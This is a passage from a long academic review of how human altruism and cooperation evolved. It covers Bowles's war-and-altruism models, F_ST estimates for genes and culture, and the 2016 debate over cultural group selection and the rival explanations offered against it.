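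They propose two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1. The first is the share of inherited variation in a trait that comes from culture rather than genes. The second is the share of variation in people's reproductive success that lies between groups, which is F_ST calculated for the number of children. In the earlier example of two villages, people averaged 1.32 children in one and 1.08 in the other, with little variation inside either. The second measure is therefore 0.9, although F_ST for altruism was only 0.36.

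A high value of the second measure is not enough to show that groups are evolving as units, because the groups' success must also depend on something they pass on. If a drought halved the number of children in one of two villages, the measure would rise even if both villages had the same norms.

The first measure, culture's share of the variation in a trait, depends on whom researchers compare. Suppose genes and culture each contribute 50 units of variation across the world. The measure is then 0.5. Within one country, where everyone attends similar schools, genes might still contribute 50 units but culture only 10. The measure falls to 0.17, although schooling affects the trait as much as before. In a commentary with two colleagues, Waring (2021) suggested tracking heritability, the genetic share of a trait's variation, which should fall as cultures become more varied and rise again if schools,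 medicine and media make them more alike.

Other recent work supports the claim that cultural evolution is fast. *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* (Cottier, 2026) describes a study in which the anthropologist Charles Perreault compared humans with nearly 6,000 other mammal species. He calculated that a typical mammal lineage would have needed 88 million years, and about 2,200 species, to occupy as much of the Earth as humans did in about 300,000 years. Alex Mesoudi welcomed the attempt to quantify the idea, but told Cottier that cooperation, language or individual intelligence might also be responsible. The calculation also does not distinguish skills that spread between individuals from norms that spread because groups competed.

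Natural selection has also continued to act on human genes. *Human Evolution May Be Undergoing a Major Shift* (Starr, 2026) gives the example of the French-Canadian island of Île aux Coudres, where women's age at first birth fell over 140 years, partly through genetic change. Waring, whom Starr quotes, asks whether people's lives today depend more on their genes or on the country where they live. For health and income, the country may well matter more. But natural selection depends on surviving children, and people in rich countries with good hospitals generally have fewer of them. The institutions of such countries can still spread if other countries copy them, but Waring and Wood's second measure counts children, so it does not capture this kind of success.

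## War, genes and measured differences between groups, 2003 to 2020

In most accounts of how genes adapted to norms, competition between groups spreads only the norms. The economist Samuel Bowles argued that in humans this competition could also have spread genes for altruism directly. He accepted the standard calculation but thought two human habits changed the values in it. Customs such as sharing food reduce the disadvantage of altruists within a group, and lethal conflict increases the advantage of groups with more altruists.

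### Sharing food and taking land

Bowles, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Astrid Hopfensitz published simulations in 2003 in which individuals inherit altruism through their genes, while groups have customs that members learn. One custom is sharing food. If everyone puts a fraction t of what they obtain into a common pot and eats equally from it, an altruist who gives up c ends up only (1 − t)c behind the others. With two thirds pooled, a sacrifice of 3 units leaves the altruist 1 unit behind. Bowles and colleagues suggest that people keep the custom because those who break it may be ostracized. In the simulations, groups that win conflicts spread their members' genes and their customs together.

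In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, Bowles (2006) turned this idea into a condition he could compare with data. He uses "reproductive leveling" to mean customs that narrow differences in how many children people have, such as monogamy, which prevents a few successful men from fathering most of the next generation.

He assumed that all land is occupied, so that a group can grow only by taking another group's territory. In each generation, a group faces a decisive contest with probability k. The winners double in number, take over the losers' land and split into two groups, and the losers disappear. Altruists improve a group's chances. Let a be the difference in the chance of survival between a group of altruists and a group of egoists. A group's expected size then rises by 2ka as it goes from no altruists to all altruists. Putting this gain and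 the reduced cost into the Price equation gives, for large groups,

F_ST / (1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c / (2ka)

The left-hand side is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them.

Bowles estimated t from studies of foragers. Among the Ache of Paraguay, about 77 per cent of the calories people obtained went to others outside their immediate families. He set t lower, at two thirds, because researchers may be more likely to measure sharing where it is common.

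He estimated k, the probability of a decisive contest per generation, from changes in territory. Five foraging peoples had gained or lost an average of 16 per cent of their land per 25 years. If winners grow by 15 per cent and losers shrink by 15 per cent, their sizes differ by 0.3 times the original size. In a decisive contest, one group doubles and the other vanishes, so the difference is 2 times the original size. Constant small gains and losses therefore have the same effect as a decisive contest with probability 0.15 per generation, or about one every seven generations. Including deaths in battle would raise the rate to one every five generations.

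He collected 13 estimates of F_ST from recent foragers. They ranged from 0.007 between neighbouring !Kung groups to 0.170 between groups of native Siberians, with a median of 0.076. Sewall Wright had guessed that the figure for human groups was about 0.02.

Nobody can measure a, so Bowles tried two values. If a is 1/2, a group of altruists survives three out of four contests with a group of egoists. If a is 1, it survives all of them.

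With the median F_ST, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. If k is 1/7 and a is 1/2, then 2ka is 0.143, and multiplying the two gives 0.0118. Without food sharing, altruism can therefore spread only if it reduces a person's expected number of children by less than about 1.2 per cent. If people share two thirds of their food, the limit triples to 3.5 per cent.

| F_ST | Largest cost without sharing | Largest cost with two thirds shared |
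|---|---|---|
| 0.170 (native Siberians) | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.076 (median) | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.02 (Wright's guess) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.007 (!Kung) | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In smaller groups, altruists get back a noticeable share of the benefit. For a coalition of five bands with 32 adults of breeding age, the limit with sharing rises to about 5 per cent.

These are large sacrifices. Bowles later calculated that, without competition between groups, a cost of 3 per cent would reduce altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a group within 150 generations. At the same F_ST, the ordinary condition F_ST > c/b would require the benefit of altruism to be 13 times its cost. Decisive contests between groups make the condition easier to meet because a small advantage can determine whether a whole group doubles or disappears.

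### Keeping groups different

The estimates of F_ST come from parts of the genome that natural selection does not affect. A gene for altruism becomes less common within every group, which might also reduce the differences between groups. Bowles found in simulations that these differences can at first increase, because egoists gain fastest in evenly mixed groups. If one group has 90 per cent altruists and another has 50 per cent, the second loses altruists almost three times as fast, so the gap widens. In the simulations, differences often grew for tens of generations before shrinking.

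The way groups split can also increase the differences between them. Villages of the Yanomamö of the Amazon tend to divide along family lines, so relatives stay together. In one studied pair of splits, the two new villages differed as much as randomly formed villages a quarter of their size. Altruists might also choose each other. If the founder of a new group recognises other people's types only a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random, the two resulting groups will differ as much as random groups of 100, however large the original group was.

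Robert Boyd, in a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, accepted that leveling could explain why altruism is stable in humans but questioned whether it could explain how altruism began. Bowles answered that altruists needed to become common in only a few of the many groups of the late Ice Age. In such a group they would decline slowly, because selection against altruists is weak when nearly everyone is one. He stressed that his calculation does not show that humans have genes for altruism.

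### Altruism and hostility to outsiders

In the 2006 model, contests happen at a fixed rate. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) let the rate depend on two traits that individuals inherit. Each individual is either an altruist or an egoist, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial").

Parochial people miss the gains that tolerant people get from peaceful dealings with other groups. Only parochial altruists fight for their group. A tolerant altruist helps the group but stays out of its wars, and a parochial egoist provokes conflicts but leaves the fighting to others. Altruism and parochialism are therefore each a disadvantage alone. Choi and Bowles found that neither would have survived without the other under conditions likely for humans of the late Ice Age, but that the two could have evolved together. Their simulated populations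 tended to settle into one of two states, one with many parochial altruists and frequent wars between groups, and the other with mostly tolerant egoists and peace.

In an essay excerpted by Bownds (2008), Bowles suggests that parochial altruists both provoked conflicts over scarce resources and helped their groups win those conflicts. This could explain why people are often generous to their own group but not to others. Learned norms could also explain it, because a norm may require people to help fellow villagers but permit them to raid strangers. This pattern of generosity is therefore only weak evidence that altruism is genetic.

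### Counting the war dead

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, rearranged the condition to find the largest cost that altruism could have had, c*, given how often people died in war. This version leaves out food sharing:

c* = 2ka · [F_ST / (1 − F_ST) + 1/n]

Here n is the number of adults in one generation of the group, and 1/n reflects the altruist's own share of the group's better chances. To estimate k, Bowles assumed that members of a losing group die and members of a winning group survive. Groups lose half their contests on average, so d, the share of all deaths that occur in war, is half of k. If 14 per cent of people die in war, k is 0.28, or about one decisive contest every four generations.

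He searched the literature for suitable evidence and kept 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic cases. War accounted for 0 to 46 per cent of deaths in the archaeological cases and 4 to 30 per cent in the ethnographic ones. The mean was 14 per cent for both.

The best test came from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Bowles had figures on war deaths for three peoples and genetic data for seven groups, with an F_ST of 0.040. For the Murngin, d is 0.207 and k is therefore 0.414. Bowles set a at 2, so 2ka is 1.656. Multiplying by 0.040/0.960 gives 0.069, so in very large groups altruism could spread even if it reduced an altruist's fitness by up to 6.9 per cent.

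| People | Deaths due to war | c*, 26 adults per generation | c*, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The results depend heavily on the value of *a*. When *a* is 2, a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its rival has a 60 per cent chance of survival, and the rival has 40 per cent. A value of 2 is four times the lower value that Bowles used in 2006. With the lower value, the figures for very large groups fall to 1.7, 0.8 and 0.4 per cent. Bowles acknowledged that there was no way to estimate *a* for foragers.

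His own example of a costly act is fighting. If everyone in a defeated group dies, whether they fought or not, and a fifth of the fighters also die when their group wins, the extra risk of fighting is 0.2 × k/2, or 0.2d. At the average rate of war deaths this is 2.8 per cent.

Both this cost and c* are proportional to d, so the amount of war cancels out of the comparison. In very large groups, willingness to fight spreads if F_ST/(1 − F_ST) is greater than 0.05/a. F_ST must therefore exceed 0.024 if a is 2, and 0.091 if a is 1/2. More frequent war makes the trait spread or disappear faster but does not affect which happens, because each war brings both the risk to fighters and the gain to their group. The amount of war does matter for altruism that is also costly in peacetime, such as caring for the sick.

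### How often did foragers fight?

Bowles calls the extent of war among early foragers controversial. His archaeological evidence is also recent. Ten of the 15 cases are less than 8,500 years old and none is older than 16,000, whereas *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. The share of deaths apparently caused by war varies widely, even between neighbouring sites. It was 46 per cent at one Nubian cemetery from 12,000 to 14,000 years ago and 3 per cent at another nearby.

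Estimates of war deaths based on skeletons can be too high or too low. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish signs of violence than their absence, and they often can't tell whether the killer belonged to another group. But many killings leave no mark on the skeleton. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

Bowles also offers indirect evidence that wars were frequent. Foraging populations can grow by more than 2 per cent a year in peaceful conditions, enough to double every 35 years, yet the human population barely grew in the 100,000 years before about 20,000 years ago. Frequent wars could explain this, especially since average temperatures sometimes changed by as much as 8 °C within two centuries and forced people to move. Hunger, cold and disease could also explain it, so slow growth alone is weak evidence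 of war.

In 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reached a different conclusion after examining 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies. A lone person had committed more than half of them, and almost two thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Unlike Fry and Söderberg, Bowles included settled foragers, who may have had more territory worth fighting over. Collins (2012), in *Conflict and social evolution*, quotes Bowles as noting in a later article that some people doubt Darwin's account because they think war began only after farming.

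### Human groups and chimpanzee groups

The estimates of F_ST are easier to challenge, because researchers can measure genetic differences between living groups. In *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans* (2011), Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues criticised the estimates that Bowles had used.

Some of the estimates came from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, or from the Y chromosome, which passes only from father to son. Where women usually move to their husbands' villages, Y chromosomes stay where they are and differ sharply between villages even though the rest of the genome mixes. Most of the groups also lived too far apart to have fought each other, and distant groups tend to differ more than neighbours because they exchange fewer migrants.

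Langergraber and colleagues instead used DNA inherited from both parents. They compared 25 pairs of chimpanzee groups living within 20 kilometres of each other with pairs of human groups living within 500 kilometres. Their main measure was D, which, like F_ST, increases as groups diverge. The DNA markers they used come in many variants, which can keep F_ST low even when groups share few of them.

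| Pairs of groups | Average D |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.076 |
| Human foragers | 0.040 |
| Human foragers from different language families | 0.085 |
| Human food producers | 0.075 |

The chimpanzee figure is not comparable to Bowles's median F_ST, although the two happen to be equal. Human groups did not differ significantly more than chimpanzee groups in any of these comparisons, and forager groups on the whole differed less. Only 14 pairs of forager groups spoke languages from different families. Langergraber and colleagues also calculated F_ST and concluded that human groups differ less than Bowles had assumed.

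Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, and their share of deaths from such attacks may match that of humans in traditional societies. If genetic differences and lethal conflict were enough to produce large-scale altruism, chimpanzees should have it too. In 2006, Bowles had instead used chimpanzees to support his argument, citing an F_ST of 0.102 among them as a reason to think that his human estimates were not too high.

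The comparison with chimpanzees weakens Bowles's 2009 argument more than his 2006 one. In 2006, he relied on food sharing and other customs that chimpanzees lack or have only in rudimentary form. Sharing two thirds of food triples the fitness loss at which altruism can still evolve. In 2009 he left sharing out, and even raised the possibility that war had produced altruism in other animals. But if sharing is what makes humans different, learned customs have to come before genetic group selection.

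### Genes and answers in neighbouring countries

Adrian Bell, Richerson and McElreath made the first direct comparison of genetic and cultural F_ST in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope…* (2009). They calculated cultural F_ST between neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took genetic F_ST for the same pairs of countries from published estimates.

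Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* explains how F_ST works for a survey. Each question is treated as a location in the genome, and each answer as a gene variant. Suppose 63 per cent of people in one country and 37 per cent in another agree with a statement. F_ST for that question, calculated as for the two villages, is 0.13²/0.25, or about 0.068. Averaging over many questions gives a single figure for the pair of countries.

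Genetic differences between neighbouring countries were much smaller than cultural ones. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, the geneticist and writer Razib Khan uses the medians from the 2009 paper to work out how large the benefits of altruism would have to be for it to spread. The net gain of a group of altruists would have to be at least 14 times the cost to each altruist if altruism were cultural, and about 312 times if it were genetic. These ratios correspond to an F_ST of about 0.066 for culture and 0.0032 for genes. An F_ST of 0.0032 is about what would result if 53 per cent of people in one country and 47 per cent in the other carried a gene variant.

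The next table uses the total benefit b, as in the condition F_ST > c/b, which makes the required ratio 1/F_ST.

| Groups | F_ST | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, Bowles's median for foragers | 0.076 | 13 |
| Genes, peoples of Arnhem Land | 0.040 | 25 |
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.0032 | 310 |
| Genes, 27 neighbouring Congolese peoples (highest) | 0.002 | 500 |
| Culture, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 15 |
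| Culture, countries compared by Muthukrishna and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |

The Congolese figure comes from a study of neighbouring ethnic groups in Kasai Central province, cited by Handley and Mathew (2020) in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. Even if these groups shared two thirds of their food and fought as often as Bowles assumed in 2006, altruism could evolve in very large groups only if it reduced a person's number of children by at most about 0.09 per cent. Handley and Mathew measured cultural F_ST among Kenyan herders. They also report that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, who compared the United States and China with other countries, found cultural differences of up to 0.12 even within countries.

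If Bowles's genetic figure for foragers is right, early bands differed in their genes slightly more than neighbouring countries now differ in their answers to a survey. Bell and his co-authors doubted this because data from living people do not support an F_ST as high as 0.076 between neighbours. But they accepted that modern countries may be a poor guide to the Ice Age, when populations were much smaller and chance had more influence on their genes.

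Under Wright's formula, an F_ST of 0.076 corresponds to about three immigrants per group per generation, and one of 0.002 to about 125. Three immigrants would be about a tenth of a group with 32 breeding adults, which is an ordinary rate for foragers. For a people with 1,000 breeding adults, they would be 0.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with what anthropologists know about marriage between peoples. The genetic argument is therefore much more plausible for small coalitions of bands than for the large groups whose cooperation most needs explaining.

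### From survey answers to selection

Cultural F_ST is an indirect measure of cooperation. A person's answer to a question about God or the government need not affect what they do for other people, and someone who says that cheating on taxes is wrong may still cheat. Bell and his co-authors measured how much countries differ in their survey answers in general, which does not show how much they differ in willingness to dig a canal or fight in a war.

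Competition can also spread a difference only if people pass it on. People in two countries may give different answers because one country is richer or has a different school system, and the differences could disappear once circumstances changed. Comparing French and German speakers across the language border in Switzerland is a stricter test, since both groups live in the same country. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* reports that the two groups are almost identical genetically but make different choices about health and having children. Learned differences can evidently persist even when they affect survival and reproduction.

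The required ratios of benefit to cost also come from a model in which costs and benefits add up. Outside such a model, according to *Why Cultural Distance Can Promote – or Impede – Group-Beneficial Outcomes*, there is no basis for calling an F_ST of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 large or small. For example, no minimum ratio of 15 applies in a village where fines already make working the better choice, and an F_ST close to 1 may mean only that each village is stuck with its own norm.

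Finally, selection needs more than differences between groups. Two neighbouring countries could answer every survey question differently for centuries without either growing at the other's expense. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of wine growers in three regions of California, calculated cultural F_ST for 44 farming practices and treated it as a first step. F_ST shows how much room there is for competition between regions to favour a practice, but not whether a region that adopted the practice prospered or whether others then copied it.

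## Rival explanations and the debate of 2011 to 2024

Surveys can show that neighbouring countries have different norms, but not why people in either country cooperate. Many biologists and evolutionary psychologists (who study the mind as a product of ancestral conditions) think that individuals' own interests explain human cooperation well enough. The two sides debated the question in 2016 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with critics' comments and the authors' reply. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, by Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, presented five kinds of evidence for their theory, and 27 commentaries followed.

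### Five kinds of evidence

Richerson and his 13 co-authors reasoned as Darwin had. If groups differ, and those differences persist across generations and affect which groups succeed, then selection will act on groups. They turned this reasoning into five questions and accepted that if the answer to any of them was no, researchers should look for other explanations.

One question was whether people inherit culture in a Darwinian way. A study of 47 customs in 277 African societies found that rules about family and kinship tend to follow language families, with a weaker influence from local vegetation. Ancestry would matter much less if people invented institutions afresh to suit local conditions. Another question was whether this inheritance includes norms. The evidence offered was mainly research with children, who learn norms easily and prefer teachers with their own accent.

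Richerson and colleagues calculated F_ST from opinion surveys to see whether groups differ enough for cultural group selection to act on them. Saudis and Lebanese differed greatly over whether clergy should have political power (0.61), while Democrats and Republicans in the US state of Georgia hardly differed over spending on AIDS in Africa (0.008).

The authors drew their evidence of competition from wars, religions and business. British firms led the early synthetic dye industry, but German firms persuaded their governments to support university chemists and then hired the chemists' students. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market, and British and American firms later copied their research laboratories.

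Lastly, the authors looked for human traits that seem designed to benefit groups. Lying takes little effort, so listeners will pay attention to speech only if most speakers are honest. Language therefore requires trust among people who are not close relatives. The authors also cited religion and the punishment of rule-breakers.

Five positive answers would show that cultural group selection can happen, but not how much cooperation it explains, and Richerson, Baldini and colleagues admitted that nobody had measured its strength. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, pointed out that the article's title described the process as essential, while its conclusion was only that researchers should take it seriously. Herbert Gintis, who had helped to build models of cultural group selection, called it a framework for explanations rather than an explanation. In their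 reply to the commentaries, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) agreed with Gintis, but still counted most commentators as accepting that the process plays some part in human evolution.

### Instincts from small groups

Some critics attribute modern generosity to a mismatch between the conditions in which human psychology evolved and those of today. They argue that members of small bands rarely dealt with anyone they would never see again, so kin selection and reciprocity favoured generous habits, which people now apply to strangers too.

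In 2011 Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby supported this idea with simulations. Pairs of individuals met either once or repeatedly, and each had only unreliable clues about which it would be. Some played tit for tat and the others never helped. The individuals evolved to help often, even when the clues suggested a single meeting.

This happens because one of the two possible mistakes does much more harm than the other. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit and the partner gains 3, repeated meetings last ten rounds, and the partner plays tit for tat. In a single meeting, helping leaves a person 1 unit worse off than refusing. In a repeated meeting, a person who helps earns 20 and one who never helps earns 3, so refusing loses 17. Helping is better if the chance of meeting again is more than 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent. If half of all partners never help, the chance has to exceed 11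 per cent.

Matthew Zefferman, who co-wrote the 2016 article, had objected in 2014 that the simulation left out other sensible strategies. Someone could refuse at first and start helping if the partner turned up again. In the example, this person gains 3 in the first round and loses 1 in the second, when the partner retaliates. The two then help each other for eight rounds, which brings the person's total to 18, compared with 20 for helping from the start. Helping from the start therefore beats this strategy only if the chance of meeting again exceeds a third. Delton and Krasnow replied that Zefferman's work had independently replicated their result. Zefferman also argued more broadly that repeated meetings have many stable outcomes, so learning the local norm does better than always cooperating.

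Pairs are also the easiest case for reciprocity. In 2015 Krasnow, Delton, Cosmides and Tooby simulated groups and let punishers act only some of the time. Free riders could respond to punishment by contributing, and everyone belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment then evolved without selection between groups, because punishers benefited from the contributions of the people they had punished.

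In the farming example, this benefit depends on group size. Suppose a punisher pays half of what the offender loses, as in the earlier example of fines. In the group of ten, a lone punisher must pay about 0.25 units to make a day's idleness unprofitable, and gets back 0.5 units for each day the idler then works. On the canal with a thousand farmers, the punisher must pay about 0.5 units and gets back 0.005 a day, so the fine would have to keep the idler at work for about 100 days for the punisher to break even.

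Tooby and Cosmides argue that abilities can work on a larger scale than the one they evolved on. Eyes that evolved to see things a few miles away can also see stars. They think instincts for exchange, threats and alliances can likewise support worldwide trade and large states. Norms can also change faster than competition between groups would allow. The French Revolution, for example, swept away institutions that had developed over a thousand years.

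Critics also question the experiments that seem to show selfless motives. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give a stranger, and many give something. John List found in 2007 that people gave much less when the rules also let them take money from the stranger. In another experiment, bystanders almost stopped punishing unfair players once they could reward them instead. Krasnow and colleagues found that people punished partners who had cheated them personally, and only those they meant to deal with again, which looks more like bargaining than defending a norm.

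Richerson and colleagues replied that List's players took little, and that very few took anything when both players had worked for their money. They also doubted that ancestral societies were as small as the mismatch hypothesis implies. Living foragers often share camps with distant relatives and unrelated people, and their societies number from a few hundred to a few thousand. The mismatch hypothesis also does not easily explain differences between societies, such as why bystanders rarely punish in the smallest ones.

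Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand proposed a version that allows for such differences, in which people learn whatever strategy usually benefits them in daily life and apply it in unusual situations too. In one experiment, some participants first played under rules that rewarded selfishness and others under rules that rewarded cooperation. Those rewarded for selfishness were much less generous to strangers afterwards, but only when they relied on intuition. This explanation requires learning but no competition between groups. Richerson and colleagues largely accepted it, but added that institutions determine which strategies succeed, and that these institutions also need explaining.

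Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik proposed that human generosity originated in shared child care. They tested 24 groups from 15 primate species to see whether animals would provide food to others without getting any themselves. The best predictor of whether they did was how much animals other than the mother helped to raise the young, and humans fitted the pattern. This may explain why people like to help, but it does less to explain how a thousand farmers cooperate on a canal. Burkart and van Schaik accept that there is a strong case for cultural group selection in large societies.

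### Choosing partners

People can also protect themselves from free riders by working with somebody else. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that the resulting competition for partners produced the human sense of fairness.

Suppose two equally skilled hunters can catch 10 units of meat together. A hunter who offers his partner only 3 will lose him if finding a fair hunter takes less than 2 units' worth of effort. A hunter who offers 7 keeps his partners but eats less than he could. If changing partners is easy, an equal split does better than either. A hunter who contributes twice as much as others can demand twice as much, so fair shares are in proportion to contributions. Baumard and his co-authors think that selection favoured a sincere wish to be fair, because people who only pretend risk losing their reputation.

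In a commentary on the 2016 article, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compared this process to the evolution of the peacock's tail. Peahens prefer showy males, so tails grow until their drawbacks outweigh the extra matings. If people prefer generous partners, generosity could grow in the same way, along with guilt and concern about what others think. Leaving a bad partner also works as a punishment, since it may do little harm to the person who leaves and a great deal to the abandoned partner.

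Richerson and colleagues replied that partner choice probably operates in every social species and so cannot by itself explain why humans are unusual. Henrich had made a similar argument about kin selection and reciprocity. Henrich and Boyd added that any account based on reputation must explain why the standards for a good reputation differ between societies. People can earn one by leading an attack or contributing to a feast, but in some societies also by observing food taboos or having their daughters' genitals cut.

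Partner choice works best in ventures that people can leave. A farmer can choose his hunting companions, but an irrigation canal waters the fields of everyone who lives along it, including those who don't help maintain it. Villagers could refuse to hunt with people who shirk canal work, but they would first have to agree that shirking is a reason to refuse. That agreement is a norm, and partner choice does not explain why one village has it and another does not.

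### Rules as bargains

Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Wrangham argued in their commentary that individuals make rules to serve themselves, and that these rules often happen to serve the group. They developed the idea in a 2017 paper, arguing that the content of rules reflects how well different parties can enforce their interests.

Where power is unequal, leaders impose rules. When a Cheyenne man borrowed a horse without asking, the military chiefs settled the quarrel, banned such borrowing and threatened to whip anyone who tried to keep a borrowed horse. Tswana chiefs in southern Africa banned beer and set up a police force. The powerful can also make rules that benefit only themselves, such as the food taboos that elders in some societies impose on everyone else.

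Where power is more equal, people can agree on rules. Miners in the California gold rush met in their camps and voted on claims and safety. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey took ten years to perfect a system that limited overfishing and gave each of them a reason to report violations. This was far faster than the spread of a norm through clan extinction, which takes centuries.

Amir, Jordan and Rand made a similar argument about voting. Suppose the ten farmers vote on how many days everyone must spend on the ditch, and the median vote binds them all. No farmer can work less than the others, so each gains 4 units from every compulsory day, and even selfish farmers will vote for work.

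Richerson and colleagues doubted that leaders' interests coincide with the group's often enough. A selfish chief would do better to keep a stolen horse, or to punish only people he disliked. Dominant animals can also coerce others, yet no animal society has built up complex rules for protecting property or producing public goods. When leaders do make a useful rule, perhaps by mistake, competition between groups can preserve it.

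This reply works better against the example of chiefs than against that of miners, because a majority of miners could see that they wanted secure claims even if nobody had defeated the neighbouring camp. Richerson and colleagues pointed out that voting is itself an institution that some groups have and others lack, so it can spread through competition between groups. But even if voting spreads this way, bargaining could still create good rules in the first place, at least in communities small enough for everyone to meet.

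### What should count as group selection

In 2011 the biologists Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner published a list of 16 common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans. By their definition, a farmer who works to avoid fines is not an altruist, even if his work benefits a thousand others. West and his co-authors also distinguish how a behaviour works from why it evolved. In their view, copying a custom or wanting to help is a mechanism, and biologists still have to explain why selection favoured people who copy or help. Advocates of cultural group selection reply that culture can also be a cause, because customs such as dairying change which genes succeed.

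In a 2012 essay, "The False Allure of Group Selection", the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the word "selection". Natural selection acts on things that copy themselves many times with random errors, and the variety that leaves the most copies prevails. He argued that empires and religions rarely work this way. People usually call an empire successful because it is large, rich or long-lived, not because it has many daughter empires. Its institutions also come from people trying to solve problems, whereas mutations are blind.

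New Guinea clans come closer to Pinker's standard than copying between neighbours does, because they split and their daughter clans keep their norms. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin argued in 2016 that war, migration and imitation have little in common. A group that wins a war can spread a norm that harms the individuals who follow it. But people who move to a better-run country, or copy its laws, generally do so for their own benefit. A firm that copies German research laboratories is not allying itself with the firms that already have them. Morin thought that calling this group selection left out the central part of the idea.

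Richerson and colleagues said they were not attached to the name, but they defended their treatment of imitation. They argued that people who copy an institution seldom know exactly why it works. If it depends on some members making sacrifices, newcomers may learn to make them too. In their view, copying can therefore spread altruism even if everyone who copies is looking for personal gain.

The psychologists Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp would speak of group selection only when the fate of a group causes the fate of its members, which they consider rare. When a battleship sinks, for example, its sailors die because their ship lost. In an ordinary battle, a group's losses are just the sum of what happened to its members. The Price equation does not distinguish the two cases, since it finds a between-group component in both. The 2016 article accepted that researchers must establish the causes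 case by case.

Cultural fitness raises a more serious problem, because a custom can spread while its followers have few children. Nesse mentioned the Shakers, a celibate religious group with 6,000 members in the mid-nineteenth century. They could persist only by attracting outsiders, and one small community remains today.

Barclay and Krupp objected that cultural group selection explains costly helping as a mistake by people whose way of learning usually serves them well. If people learn selectively enough to avoid such mistakes, customs that leave their followers with fewer children should be rare and short-lived. Such customs could last for centuries if people cannot tell useful customs from harmful ones. This disagreement is about how people learn, and replacing the term "group selection" would not change any prediction about which norms spread.

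### Traits that only groups have

The group traits discussed so far are averages, such as the share of villagers who dig. Paul Smaldino, another co-author of the 2016 article, argued in 2014 that the most important traits of human groups are instead the ways people with different roles work together. A ship's crew, for example, needs a navigator, a cook and people to handle the sails. How they work together is a trait of the whole crew that no single sailor has, and a ship with 20 navigators would not do better than a ship with one.

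Read's commentary gives a good example, although he uses it to criticise the 2016 article. The Netsilik Inuit of northern Canada hunted seals in winter by posting about 20 men at different breathing holes in the ice. Each hunter had 12 partners, whom his mother had chosen from his distant kin when he was born. Each partner had a right to a particular part of any seal the hunter caught, and the hunter's wife gave the parts to the partners' wives. A hunter did not have to decide whether to be generous, because the seal belonged to him and his partners together, and nobody could expect to survive for long by hunting alone.

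As with the Nuer lineages, nobody could adopt this system alone, so models in which people copy one another's behaviour explain little about how it begins. Smaldino thought that roles also complicate the equivalence between kin selection and group selection, because the value of a person's help depends on who else is in the group. Competition between groups becomes easier to imagine, since one group has the whole system and another lacks it. But individuals who want to survive the winter can also agree to set it up, so a group-level trait is not in itself evidence of group selection. Richerson and colleagues replied to Read that ideas about kinship matter to their theory because people use them to build the organisations that compete.

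### Disputes over the field evidence

Other commentators thought that the 2016 article exaggerated the differences between groups. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson had compared 700 versions of one folktale from 31 European peoples. About 9 per cent of the variation lay between peoples, a larger share than for genes. But when they included geographic distance in the analysis, distance explained 6.6 per cent of the variation between individual tales, and membership of a people explained only 3.7 per cent.

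A gradual change across a region can look like a boundary between peoples. Suppose the share of villagers who follow a custom falls steadily from 90 per cent at the western end of a region to 10 per cent at the eastern end, 800 kilometres away. If one people occupies the western half and another the eastern half, they average 70 and 30 per cent, which gives an F_ST of 0.16. But two villages 10 kilometres apart on either side of the border differ by only one percentage point, and their F_ST is about 0.0001. If only neighbouring villages compete, there is almost no variation between competitors for selection to act on.

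Ross and Atkinson also cited a study of nine indigenous peoples in Taiwan, whose folk songs differed about a tenth as much as their genes. Bell and his co-authors had found the reverse in modern countries. Richerson and colleagues replied that folktales may spread simply because people enjoy them, and that researchers could also calculate F_ST for groups defined by geography. Ross and Atkinson suggested looking at political and religious institutions, which a group tends to either have or lack.

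Shakti Lamba questioned whether people learn to cooperate from others. In games played for real money in 14 villages of the Pahari Korwa, an Indian people, she found little sign that players copied either the majority or the most successful. They were especially unlikely to copy generous players. Some of the differences between the villages reflected their size and the age of their members. In a separate experiment, people in larger villages left less salt for others.

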